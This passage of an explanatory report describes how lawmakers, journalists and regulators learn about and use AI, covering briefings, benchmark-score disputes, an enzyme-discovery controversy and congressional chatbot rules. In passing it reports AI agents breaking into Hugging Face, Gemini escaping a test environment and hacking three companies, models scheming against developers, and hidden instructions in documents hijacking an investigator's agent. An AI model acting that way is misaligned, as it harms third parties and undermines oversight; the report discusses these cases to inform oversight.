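The waiting group is needed because people also learn from the news and from taking the test. If the briefed group's average improved from 0.30 to 0.20 and the waiting group's from 0.30 to 0.27, about 0.07 of the improvement would be due to the briefing. With 30 people in each group, the organiser could distinguish only a fairly large effect from chance. The organiser should test everyone again a few months later, ideally with a newer model, to see whether the knowledge lasts. Aides would be more willing to take part if the organiser published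 only group averages.

### Who chooses what officials see

Most people who offer to brief officials want something from them. For example, Anthropic gave House Homeland Security members a live demonstration of Mythos, a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A committee aide told CyberScoop, a news site, that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to "the most advanced U.S. models". Anthropic sells such models. The aide may well be right, but Anthropic had no reason to show members how well a competitor's cheaper model could do the same job.

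AI companies also have far more opportunities to make their case than their critics do. Using public records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. But at the department responsible for technology, meetings with industry outnumbered those with everyone else by nearly nine to one.

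Advocates also choose what to show. ControlAI's advisers bring press articles about AI's dangers and an experiment in which models schemed against their developers, then ask for a signature. NCITE was not promoting anything on 22 April, but it studies terrorism, so it showed members how AI could help terrorists.

One remedy is to let officials hear people who disagree. The witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on AI security included a Google executive and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Officials can also choose the questions themselves, as members did at NCITE's demonstration. They can ask every briefer to show a few things that the model gets wrong, and they learn something useful even if a company refuses.

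These remedies work only if officials already know what to ask. Kosar thinks legislators need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told". A fellow could do this for one office, and a revived OTA could do it for all of Congress.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in teach lawmakers more?

Politicians reacted so quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 that the incident may seem to have achieved more than two years of briefings had. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on 23 July, days after the news came out, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026), in September.

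But many lawmakers were already worried. At a House roundtable in April, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Sobel's amendment had proposed a similar shutdown power in Britain four months before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act, which would make developers report safety incidents, was introduced on the same day as the "kill switch" bill but came from a draft its sponsors had published on 4 June. By mid-September, none of the bills made from that draft had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

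The break-in therefore advanced ideas that already existed, some of them developed by people who had learned about AI from briefings. The incident is also not the only reason for politicians' interest since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes an exit poll in which more than half of voters in the midterm elections said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

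An incident has an advantage over a briefing because nobody staged it to win an argument, and it is hard to dismiss as speculation. But the company involved holds most of the evidence, and a single dramatic failure is a poor guide to how often such failures happen or what will go wrong next. And a power to shut down a model is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time to stop it.

Nobody can randomly assign officials to experience an incident, but a legislature could give the same aides the forecasting test every few months. Comparing their results before and after the next incident would show whether their predictions had become more accurate or only more pessimistic.

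## What do journalists need to report AI progress accurately?

Few voters or officials will attend a briefing on AI or read a system card. Most learn what AI can do from the news, so a mistake in a widely shared story can widen the understanding gap for many people. Reporters also uncover things that companies have decided not to publish.

### What companies leave out

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into the networks of three companies during a test of its hacking skills. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, the testing firm Irregular had told Gemini to get information from an invented company. A real company had the same name, and the test system was connected to the internet by mistake. Gemini guessed a password in one case. In the other two, it found and used login details that other companies had exposed online.

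Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but not the public. It confirmed the break-ins only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents, and Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was one of the few AI companies that hadn't.

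Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's reasons, which were that nobody had been harmed and that Gemini had stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. These are reasonable arguments, but the public couldn't judge them until the Journal asked. Most of what is known about the incident still comes from Google, including the claim that Gemini stopped by itself. A reporter can't make a company hand over the logs that would show whether it did, but a regulator who reads the story may be able to.

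A story that gets the main facts right can still introduce errors. The Hindustan Times headline *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the victims as AI companies, although Google hadn't revealed who they were.

Some of this work takes more patience than technical skill. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September launch page for its GPT-6 Astra model and found that five figures had changed within hours. Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) dropped from 4.2 to 2 per cent and later returned to 4.2. The listed score of a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then rose to 83. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact set-up, and that it had made fixes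 so that users could compare models properly.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that some of the score changes favoured Anthropic, and that Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thinks scores routinely move in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggests that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. If the test had 250 questions, the two hallucination rates would amount to about ten wrong answers and five, a difference that could easily be chance.

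### One model, two scores

The nonprofit ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, on the day OpenAI launched it.

The difference came from the harness, or scaffolding, around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its standard harness treats every company's model alike, and that the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

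| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in its best run on the standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The table may also explain another change Forlini noticed. OpenAI's press draft gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which is its adapter score at maximum effort, while the published page gave almost 100. OpenAI may simply have switched to the setting with the best result.

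On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 7.8 per cent, an eightfold increase. Many outlets instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored on a different harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage.

An accurate headline would have been "OpenAI's new model scores 63% on reasoning games, up from 8%", with the near-perfect score and the reason for it in the first paragraph. Journalists could have reported both scores on deadline, since Buntz (2026) put them in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the software developer Willison gave both on his blog the same day.

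Reporters also had some warning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness made Sol look worse than it was. The Decoder reported at the time that Sol had reached 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings, ahead of 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but noted that OpenAI wasn't using the official test environment.

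OpenAI had a point, though. A regulator who wants to know what a skilled user could get out of Astra should look at the higher score because, according to TNW, any developer can use the same memory features. The lower score, 62.7 per cent, is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but a story that gave only that score would have understated what people can do with Astra.

Sceptical stories need checking too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize describes a difference in how the model's memory works, not in the wording of the prompts.

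OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that, and noted that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. But ARC Prize's president says on OpenAI's launch page that Astra effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". He meant that on 96 per cent of levels Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who completed them. The quotation doesn't mention that Astra was using the adapter. A headline that left out "on the benchmark" would make a much bigger claim.

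Artificial Analysis, meanwhile, gave Astra 61 on its index, the same score as the model it replaced. A reporter could therefore have found a respectable source for either "huge leap" or "no better than the last one". CAISSI no longer publishes its reports on particular models, so reporters have one fewer independent result to check either story against.

### Who found the enzymes?

The dispute over Anthropic's biology research was harder to report, because the important evidence was private. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that its Claude model had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system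 spotted by Claude model*, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to one of the genes, which is found in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about them with Claude. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Irish Times, sets out both accounts. They contradict each other less than they seem to, and a journalist can tell them apart by asking a few questions.

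A reporter who asked only whether anyone had published work on the system, and not whether anyone had already found it, would have called the discovery new. Anthropic said it knew of no published work describing the system, and Mestre agrees that his team hadn't published. But Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who was not part of Mestre's team, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

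Journalists also need to know which part of a discovery is claimed to be new. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the repeats beside it. Mestre says his team knew about the repeats more than a year earlier. He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers some of the enzymes, so a reporter could check whether the repeats also appear in it.

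The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to show Mestre used Claude extensively in his research. This is good evidence that he shared his findings with Claude, but not that Anthropic used them. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists couldn't see them. Mestre told CNN, in a report Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he couldn't show Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had known more and steered the search more than the announcement suggested.

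Anthropic's biologists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from but didn't publish the exact instructions. Journalists could check how much help the agents had if they could see those instructions, the reasons for choosing those five enzymes and the agents' logs. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

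The last question is what the system does, and nobody knows yet. Anthropic said so, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told the UN Security Council that the system "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell. A fair headline after Mestre spoke would have been "Anthropic says AI agents found unusual enzyme system in viruses; Copenhagen biologist says his team already knew of it".

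What the agents can do matters more to an overseer than who deserves the credit. If the agents never encountered Mestre's work and nobody steered them towards the answer, they found within a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study, which would be impressive even if they weren't first.

### Does the press exaggerate?

Research on AI coverage has mostly found that reporters rely too much on companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

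For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan, Princeton researchers sceptical of claims about AI, reviewed more than 50 articles. They found reporters repeating companies' publicity, comparing AI loosely with human intelligence and leaving out what a tool couldn't do. Because they were looking for exaggeration, their list can't show how often reporters understate what AI can do.

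Both studies also predate today's AI agents. A more useful study now would collect press statements about what AI can and can't do, and compare each one with the best test results available when it was published. This would identify both reporting that overstates AI's abilities by relying on press releases and reporting that understates them by relying on what chatbots could do in 2023.

### Who pays for better reporting?

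The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays for early-career reporters to spend several months or more in established newsrooms. It also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that also pays for research on AI's dangers, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The Pulitzer Center trains reporters to cover AI and funds investigations, many of them into how governments and companies use algorithms on people, such as in policing and welfare.

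The usual criticism is that funders shape coverage. A funder can do this without interfering with any article. If it pays for ten reporters to cover catastrophic risks and nobody pays for ten to cover faulty welfare software, readers will hear more about catastrophe. The standard reply is that funders have no say over stories and that the host newsroom's editors decide what to print. This addresses interference, but not funders' influence over which subjects get reporters.

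Newsrooms without such grants can also have conflicts of interest. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, and The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023. An outlet can at least disclose these ties in the stories they affect. Editors could also compare a funded reporter's subjects and sources with those of colleagues on the same desk.

A cheaper way to help reporters is to put them in touch with experts. SciLine, a service of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, finds scientists for reporters on deadline for free. In the enzyme story, reporters needed a biologist who had no stake in Anthropic's claim and could say what it left unproven.

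### Using AI to report on AI

Reporters also use AI to search more documents than they could read. In 2024 The New York Times used it to help search hundreds of hours of leaked recordings of election activists' meetings, and reporters checked what it found.

AI document search suits journalism better than it suits some other kinds of oversight. Suppose a leak from an AI company contains 100,000 documents, of which 50 show that managers knew about a danger. A search tool picks out 500 documents, including 40 of the 50. The reporter reads those 500 instead of all 100,000 and has more than enough for a story. But she couldn't write that no other managers knew about the danger, because the evidence might be in the ten documents the tool missed.

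Asking a chatbot what happened in the news is riskier. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the claim, appeared in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

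The broadcasters collected those answers in spring 2025, and the companies have since replaced their models, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products. But a better model can still repeat a mistake it finds in the press. An assistant asked how far Astra improved on Sol could easily answer "from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent" and link to a real article.

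## How do legislatures use AI, and what holds them back?

Congressional aides use the same chatbots that the broadcasters tested, and for much more than news. Both chambers of the US Congress now allow this, each under its own rules, but few of the people the rules cover know what they are.

### What the two chambers allow

Congress started cautiously. The House of Representatives banned the free version of ChatGPT in June 2023 and Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school* reports that the House's cybersecurity office thought Copilot might leak data to cloud services the House hadn't approved. The Committee on House Administration (2024) then approved an AI policy, which it called a framework for expanded use. In summer 2025 the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and offices could sign up from January 2026. House staff may also use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini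 and Anthropic's Claude.

The Senate sorts AI tools by the data staff may put into them. Under a framework from October 2025, tier 1 covers non-sensitive data and tier 2 covers official Senate data. In March 2026 the sergeant at arms, who runs the Senate's security and computer systems, cleared Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official data. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, these were the first tools to reach tier 2. In 2023 the Senate allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. Claude was still not on the Senate's list in June.

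Copilot has access only to what a senator's aide puts into the prompt and can't search shared folders or email by itself, according to the memo in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. The rules for secret material are less clear. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee's Democrats declined to describe their chatbot policy and its Republicans didn't immediately reply.

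Neither chamber publishes its AI policy or a list of approved tools. Outsiders learn about the rules and tools from leaks and from POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff and keeps a tracker. Individual offices can be stricter than their chamber, and some members have banned AI completely. In the interview *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews 2026), the foundation's Aubrey Wilson says that some offices use AI extensively, while many staff have never written a prompt.

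### What staff do with it

*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the fullest account of daily use. Its reporters spoke to more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. Aides use chatbots to write speeches and news releases, sort letters from constituents and draft amendments. A 22-year-old press secretary asked Claude for the names of local reporters before a town hall meeting, then phoned them herself. She thinks AI saves her three or four hours a week. Another aide put years of text messages into a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with.

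Some groups have built tools for a single job. The Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, built a "Byrd Bot" that searches documents and drafts provisions to fit the Byrd Rule. That rule limits what Congress can include in a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group used it on a plan for $1.6 trillion of spending and tax cuts.

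House guidance forbids staff to enter sensitive material, such as constituents' details, into AI tools, or to use the tools to make deepfakes, take personnel decisions or finalise legislation. A chatbot may therefore help write a bill, but a person has to finish it. Copilot also will not produce criticism of parties or politicians. This keeps a publicly funded tool out of election campaigns, but it might also hinder an aide who wants a list of a cabinet secretary's broken promises.

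Most of the staff the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules. One former senior aide called his office "a free-for-all". The House can suspend or dismiss people who break the rules, and they could also face fines or prison, but nobody the Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone. Staff have to report their colleagues or themselves. Keeping Pace, a newsletter for staff, suggests that they check their chamber's guidance and then ask their chief of staff what the office allows.

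Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has gone further than most in setting rules for how her staff use AI. They must take training and face unannounced spot checks. They may use AI to improve their work but not to produce finished speeches. Other offices could adopt similar rules without waiting for their chamber to act.

### When AI drafts the bill

In summer 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its summary began with a garbled half-sentence, a time and the words "Claude responded", because an aide had pasted in a chatbot's answer without editing it. Luna replied that most staff use AI, and she was right that her aide had broken no rule.

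That mistake was easy to spot, but mistakes in the text of a bill can be much harder to find. The lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel, who turn members' ideas into legal language, have to find them. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* describes drafts with wrong terms and incorrect citations. A wrong citation could change the wrong part of an existing law.

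*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the office now spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them itself. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials, but this claim came from one person who had advised the office. Nobody has published timings. The office could settle the question by recording how many hours its lawyers spend on a sample of drafts written with and without AI.

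The office already had a heavy workload. In the Congress that ended in January 2025, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every one that members introduced. It has 59 per cent more lawyers than in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent, and 58 per cent of them now have less than ten years' service. Gizmodo's *AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* reports that the office received 72 per cent more requests in 2025 than two years earlier. AI may have contributed to the increase by making first drafts easy to produce, but the figure alone doesn't show that it did.

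This affects AI oversight indirectly. The same lawyers draft the House's bills on AI, so repairing bills that lobbyists wrote with chatbots leaves them less time to draft provisions such as a reporting rule for AI developers.

### What the spending records show

House offices have to disclose what they buy. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* searched the records from January 2025 to March 2026 for AI products and found $156,693 of spending. The first three months of 2026 accounted for $70,985 of this, 3.5 times as much as the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure is still only about $160 for each of the House's 435 members.

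| Product | Spending over five quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $112,442 | 72% |
| Otter.ai (transcription) | $19,883 | 13% |
| Claude | $13,396 | 9% |
| Descript (audio and video editing) | $9,179 | 6% |
| Others | $1,793 | 1% |

The Next Web's *Congress hasn’t written AI’s rules yet* reports a CNBC analysis that put ChatGPT's share higher, at 88 per cent over 12 months. CNBC's total includes only ChatGPT and Claude. On the same basis, POPVOX's figure would have been 89 per cent, so the two analyses agree fairly well. CNBC also found that Democratic members' offices had spent more than three times as much as Republican ones, according to Quartz (2026).

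Neither share shows which chatbot Congress uses most. The House bought its 6,000 Copilot licences centrally, and Copilot isn't named in any of the records. About half of those licences are in use, so Copilot may well have more users than ChatGPT. Gemini comes bundled with other Google products, and the only entry mentioning it is a $63.75 purchase of food or drink. The records also don't include free accounts or subscriptions that staff pay for themselves. POPVOX found no AI purchases in the Senate's records, but those are harder to search, and the Senate gives its staff licences at no cost to their offices.

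Committees, which do most of Congress's investigating, account for $33,902, or about a fifth of the total. The records don't show whether they spent it on investigations.

### Why the Senate keeps agents out

In September 2026 senators' staff still couldn't use AI agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* reports that the sergeant at arms had authorised none of them. A Senate staffer said the chamber was vetting advanced tools for specific uses but gave no timetable. The Senate doesn't publish its policy, so the rules could have changed since then. A House staffer told NPR only that tools from four companies had approval "in various scenarios", so it is unclear whether the approved tools include agents.

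One argument for keeping agents out of the Senate is that they need more access to files than chatbots do. An aide chooses what to show a chatbot, but an agent is most useful when it can search files and act on what it finds by itself. If it makes a mistake or somebody tricks it, it may send private material outside the Senate. The Senate Rules Committee told NPR that it had to secure the chamber's "constitutionally protected data". It presumably meant data covered by the constitutional protection for legislators' work, which exists partly to stop the executive branch from intimidating them. A senator's files may also contain letters from whistleblowers, who could lose their jobs if their names got out.

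Investigators have an extra reason to worry because the documents an agent reads may come from the company under investigation. A hidden instruction in one of them could make the agent skip a file or reveal what else is in the folder. A company that planted such an instruction would be taking a huge legal risk. But many people handle the documents, and the agent would have no reliable way of knowing who wrote the instruction.

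Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a nonpartisan think tank, accepts that agents could leak data but notes that email and shared online documents could too. He thinks the real obstacle is that the sergeant at arms will be blamed if something goes wrong, and so has a reason to slow most things down. He believes Senate leaders could speed up approval if they asked for it.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry-aligned policy group Chamber of Progress, goes further and calls the security objections a pretext. He argues that the largest American companies hold plenty of sensitive customer data and use these tools successfully. The comparison is partly fair, but a company can compensate customers whose data it leaks, while the Senate can't undo the exposure of a whistleblower. His group's ties to the industry are another reason to treat his claim of a pretext with caution.

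Kovacevich also thinks legislators who have never used a technology will write bad laws about it. One senior Democrat had told Axios that nobody needs to take heroin to know it needs regulating. Kovacevich replied that nobody thinks heroin has benefits worth keeping. Legislators can learn a lot from briefings and test results, but those who have watched an agent work, including where it fails, will probably find it easier to judge companies' claims about agents.

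As a compromise based on its two tiers, the Senate could let staff run agents on separate machines that hold only published material, such as hearing transcripts, company reports and agency rules. Leaking this material would do no harm because it is already public. Staff would gain experience, and the Senate would learn how often the agents make mistakes before deciding whether to give them access to private material.

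Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, says his office already uses an AI research assistant called Albert. His office didn't tell NPR what software Albert runs on or whether it complies with the rules. Moreno hopes that next year the Senate will let offices connect outside systems to its own.

### Other obstacles

Security approval is also slow in the House. Wilson (2026) told appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that it can take more than a year. She also said that staff at every training session she had led felt behind and were unsure what the rules permitted. The House has an AI Center of Excellence, but in March it had no dedicated staff or budget. Wilson was asking for $1 million for a new office that would do much the same kind of training as her foundation, but her description of the problem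 matches what staff told the Post.

The acting Librarian of Congress, whose library includes the Congressional Research Service (CRS), asked for $5.4 million for an AI system that could learn from confidential congressional data. He also said that CRS couldn't accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson objects that no AI system can meet this standard, so an expensive system would go unused. CRS has tested AI for summarizing bills for years, and thousands of bills still have no summary.

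Both parties rely on CRS, so it has good reason to protect its reputation. But it could apply the standard to the summary it publishes after an analyst's check, rather than to the software's first draft. It could then weigh the errors that remain against the time saved, and measure both on a few hundred old bills for which it already has good summaries. The Committee on House Administration held a hearing on the subject in June, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026).

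### How much of this is oversight?

Most of these uses are clerical. Drafting a press release or summarising a bill with AI saves time that an office could in principle spend on oversight, but these tasks aren't oversight themselves. Staff would be using AI for oversight if, for example, they had it compare a witness's testimony with her company's documents or track which questions an agency has failed to answer.

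Oversight is one of the official reasons for adopting AI. A person familiar with the House's operations told the Post that Congress must keep pace with the executive branch to oversee it effectively. The House's rules for the current Congress also call for AI tools "to support effective oversight". But the rest of that sentence, given in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, mentions only drafting, analysing and comparing legislative texts, which are tasks that help Congress write laws.

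Public examples of oversight are rare:

| Task | Closest example |
|---|---|
| Checking a speaker's claims during a hearing | A Vermont legislator says she does this |
| Choosing witnesses and writing questions | One congressional subcommittee has used AI for both |
| Spotting procedural tricks | An aide's bot watches the House majority |
| Tracking what many people say in public | An aide's program followed House Democrats |
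| Comparing testimony with internal documents | No known example |
| Tracking unanswered questions | No known example |

Vermont legislator Monique Priestley told The Economist (2026) that she had caught lobbyists in lies by checking their claims with AI as they spoke. This kind of use could help an overseer, but her account is the only evidence of how well it works. A chatbot can be wrong, and a legislator who relies on one during a hearing might accuse an honest witness of lying. It would be safer to treat the chatbot's answer as a reason to ask another question.

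Zachary Florman, communications director for a California Democrat, built a bot that watches two House websites and sends an alert when something changes. In Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026), he says he can't code. He built the bot in his own time, with AI's help and his own Gemini subscription. After an alert, it summarises the bill, gives arguments for and against it, and lists page numbers so that users can check. It also flags self-executing rules, which let the House change a bill by voting on the terms of debate, without a separate vote on the change. A similar bot could watch for changes to an AI company's safety policy.

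Another aide used Claude to build "Caucus Pulse", which analysed tens of thousands of social media posts by House Democrats. Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* reports that the aide worked for Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. Jeffries's office called it a short experiment in a personal capacity and said he hadn't known about it. The aide wanted to improve the party's messaging, but a committee could use the same method to collect everything an AI company's executives have said about a product and look for contradictions.

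Tracking unanswered questions would be easier still. When OpenAI replied to Senator Hawley's 16 questions, an aide could have given a chatbot both letters and asked it to quote the passage that answered each question, or say there was none. She would then have had to check at most 16 quotations and read the reply herself for any question the chatbot said was unanswered. The Senate's rules already allow this, because the aide chooses what the chatbot sees.

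The Senate's ban on agents probably hinders investigators most when they have thousands of pages to review. An aide can upload the pages in batches, but then she has to spot contradictions between batches herself, such as a date in one that conflicts with an email in another. An agent with access to the whole folder could search for these contradictions on its own.

Committees may use AI for oversight more than the public examples suggest, because they have reasons to keep quiet about how they investigate. They will soon have more to read because, according to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats who take over the committees in January have promised to investigate subjects including AI companies, chip exports, data centres and government surveillance.

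### Legislatures elsewhere

Many American state legislatures have no AI rules, and their members often need more help. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for almost everything, from policy research to writing bills. Another lawmaker told The Economist that he sometimes runs the same prompt ten or even a hundred times to see which answer is right. This catches random mistakes, but a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time.

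In late 2023, Estonia's parliament began a pilot project to develop two AI search assistants for its members, which Wilson (2025) described to a House subcommittee. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because a member who can quickly find what a minister promised three years ago is better placed to ask about it. Finland's parliament drew international attention in 2021 with an experimental hearing in which GPT-3, an early language model, played the part of an expert witness. The hearing showed members the technology, but they did not use it to check anyone's work.

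Japan's parliament, the Diet, has been much more reluctant. Until recently it didn't even allow tablets in the chamber, and senior legislators and the press strongly criticised proposals to use AI in preparing parliamentary answers. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (2024) lists projects in other countries, including Brazil and Italy, but AI tools have changed so much since then that the list is a poor guide to current practice.

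### What the public accepts

Legislators also have to consider what voters will think. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 and analysed the answers of 990 Britons and 2,117 Japanese. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"):

| Use | UK average | Japan average |
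|---|---|---|
| AI helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots making decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Respondents in both Britain and Japan preferred AI that assists legislators to AI that replaces them, but neither idea was popular. Almost half of the British respondents didn't support AI assistance at all, and nearly four in five completely rejected letting AI decide. The difference between the two uses was much smaller in Japan.

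Respondents who thought AI was beneficial were more willing to let politicians use it, and those who feared it were less willing. In Britain, graduates were more favourable than other people to AI assistance. They were less favourable to AI making decisions once the researchers controlled for attitudes to AI. Right-leaning Britons were more supportive of both uses, while in Japan political views made no clear difference. These are correlations, so they don't show that explaining AI's benefits would change anyone's mind.

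The survey is more useful for understanding how people feel about AI in politics than for deciding which tools a parliament should buy. "Helping members make better decisions" could mean transcribing a debate, recommending how to vote or finding a false statement in a company's evidence, and a voter might reasonably want one of these and object to another. People who dislike AI-written speeches may be happy for a committee to use AI to catch a company misleading it, but Pickering and colleagues didn't ask about that use.

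## How do regulators and auditors use AI, and how reliable is it?

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, was using AI to read documents several months before ChatGPT came out. Regulators call such tools suptech, short for supervisory technology. The term covers software, often using AI, that regulators use to collect and analyse information about the firms they supervise. Suptech is most developed in finance, where banks have long had to send regulators large amounts of information in standard forms.

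### From questionnaire to decision

Before someone can join a bank's board, the ECB checks whether they are "fit and proper" for the job. The bank fills in a questionnaire about the candidate. Since June 2022, the ECB has used a tool called Heimdall to read these questionnaires.

If the questionnaire arrives in a language the supervisor can't read, Heimdall translates it. The software also analyses the text and automates some of the processing (ECB, 2023), but the supervisor still decides whether the candidate is suitable. At the launch, Elizabeth McCaul, an ECB supervisor, explained that Heimdall reads text according to rules set in advance. Malay Mail (2022) quotes her as saying that it relieves supervisors of time-consuming manual tasks and leaves them more time for judgement.

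If a bank submits a questionnaire showing that a candidate was once finance director of another bank that later failed, software can translate that entry and flag it for a supervisor. The supervisor then has to find out whether the candidate caused the failure, warned against it or left two years earlier, and the questionnaire may not contain the answer. If the submitting bank left that job out, a tool that reads only the questionnaire won't find it.

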